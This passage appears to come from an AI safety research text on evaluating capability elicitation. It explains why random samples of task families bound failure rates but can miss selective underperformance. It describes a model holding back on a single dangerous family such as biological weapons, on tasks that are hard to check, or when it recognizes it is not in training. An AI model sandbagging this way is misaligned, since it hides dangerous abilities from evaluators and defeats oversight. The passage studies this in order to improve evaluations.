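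Testing only the task families that are easy to automate can understate how often elicitation fails. Suppose it fails on 30% of all families but on only 5% of the easy ones. An evaluator who tests 20 easy families has a 36% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report an upper limit of 14% on the failure rate, less than half the true figure. If the 20 families were chosen at random from the whole list, that chance would be less than 0.1%.

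A random sample of task families can still miss selective underperformance, because it puts an upper limit on the share of families where elicitation fails but doesn't identify them. If a model holds back on one family out of 1,000, a random sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including it. The evaluator would probably see 20 successes and correctly conclude that elicitation fails on at most 14% of families. But if the model holds back on the family that involves biological weapons, the evaluation has missed the ability that matters most.

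A model might also hold back only on task families that evaluators can't easily check, or only when it recognizes that it isn't in training. The successes the evaluator sees would then come from conditions in which the model performs well, and the calculated limit wouldn't apply to conditions in which it holds back. Testing more families of the same kind would lower the limit without making it apply to those conditions.
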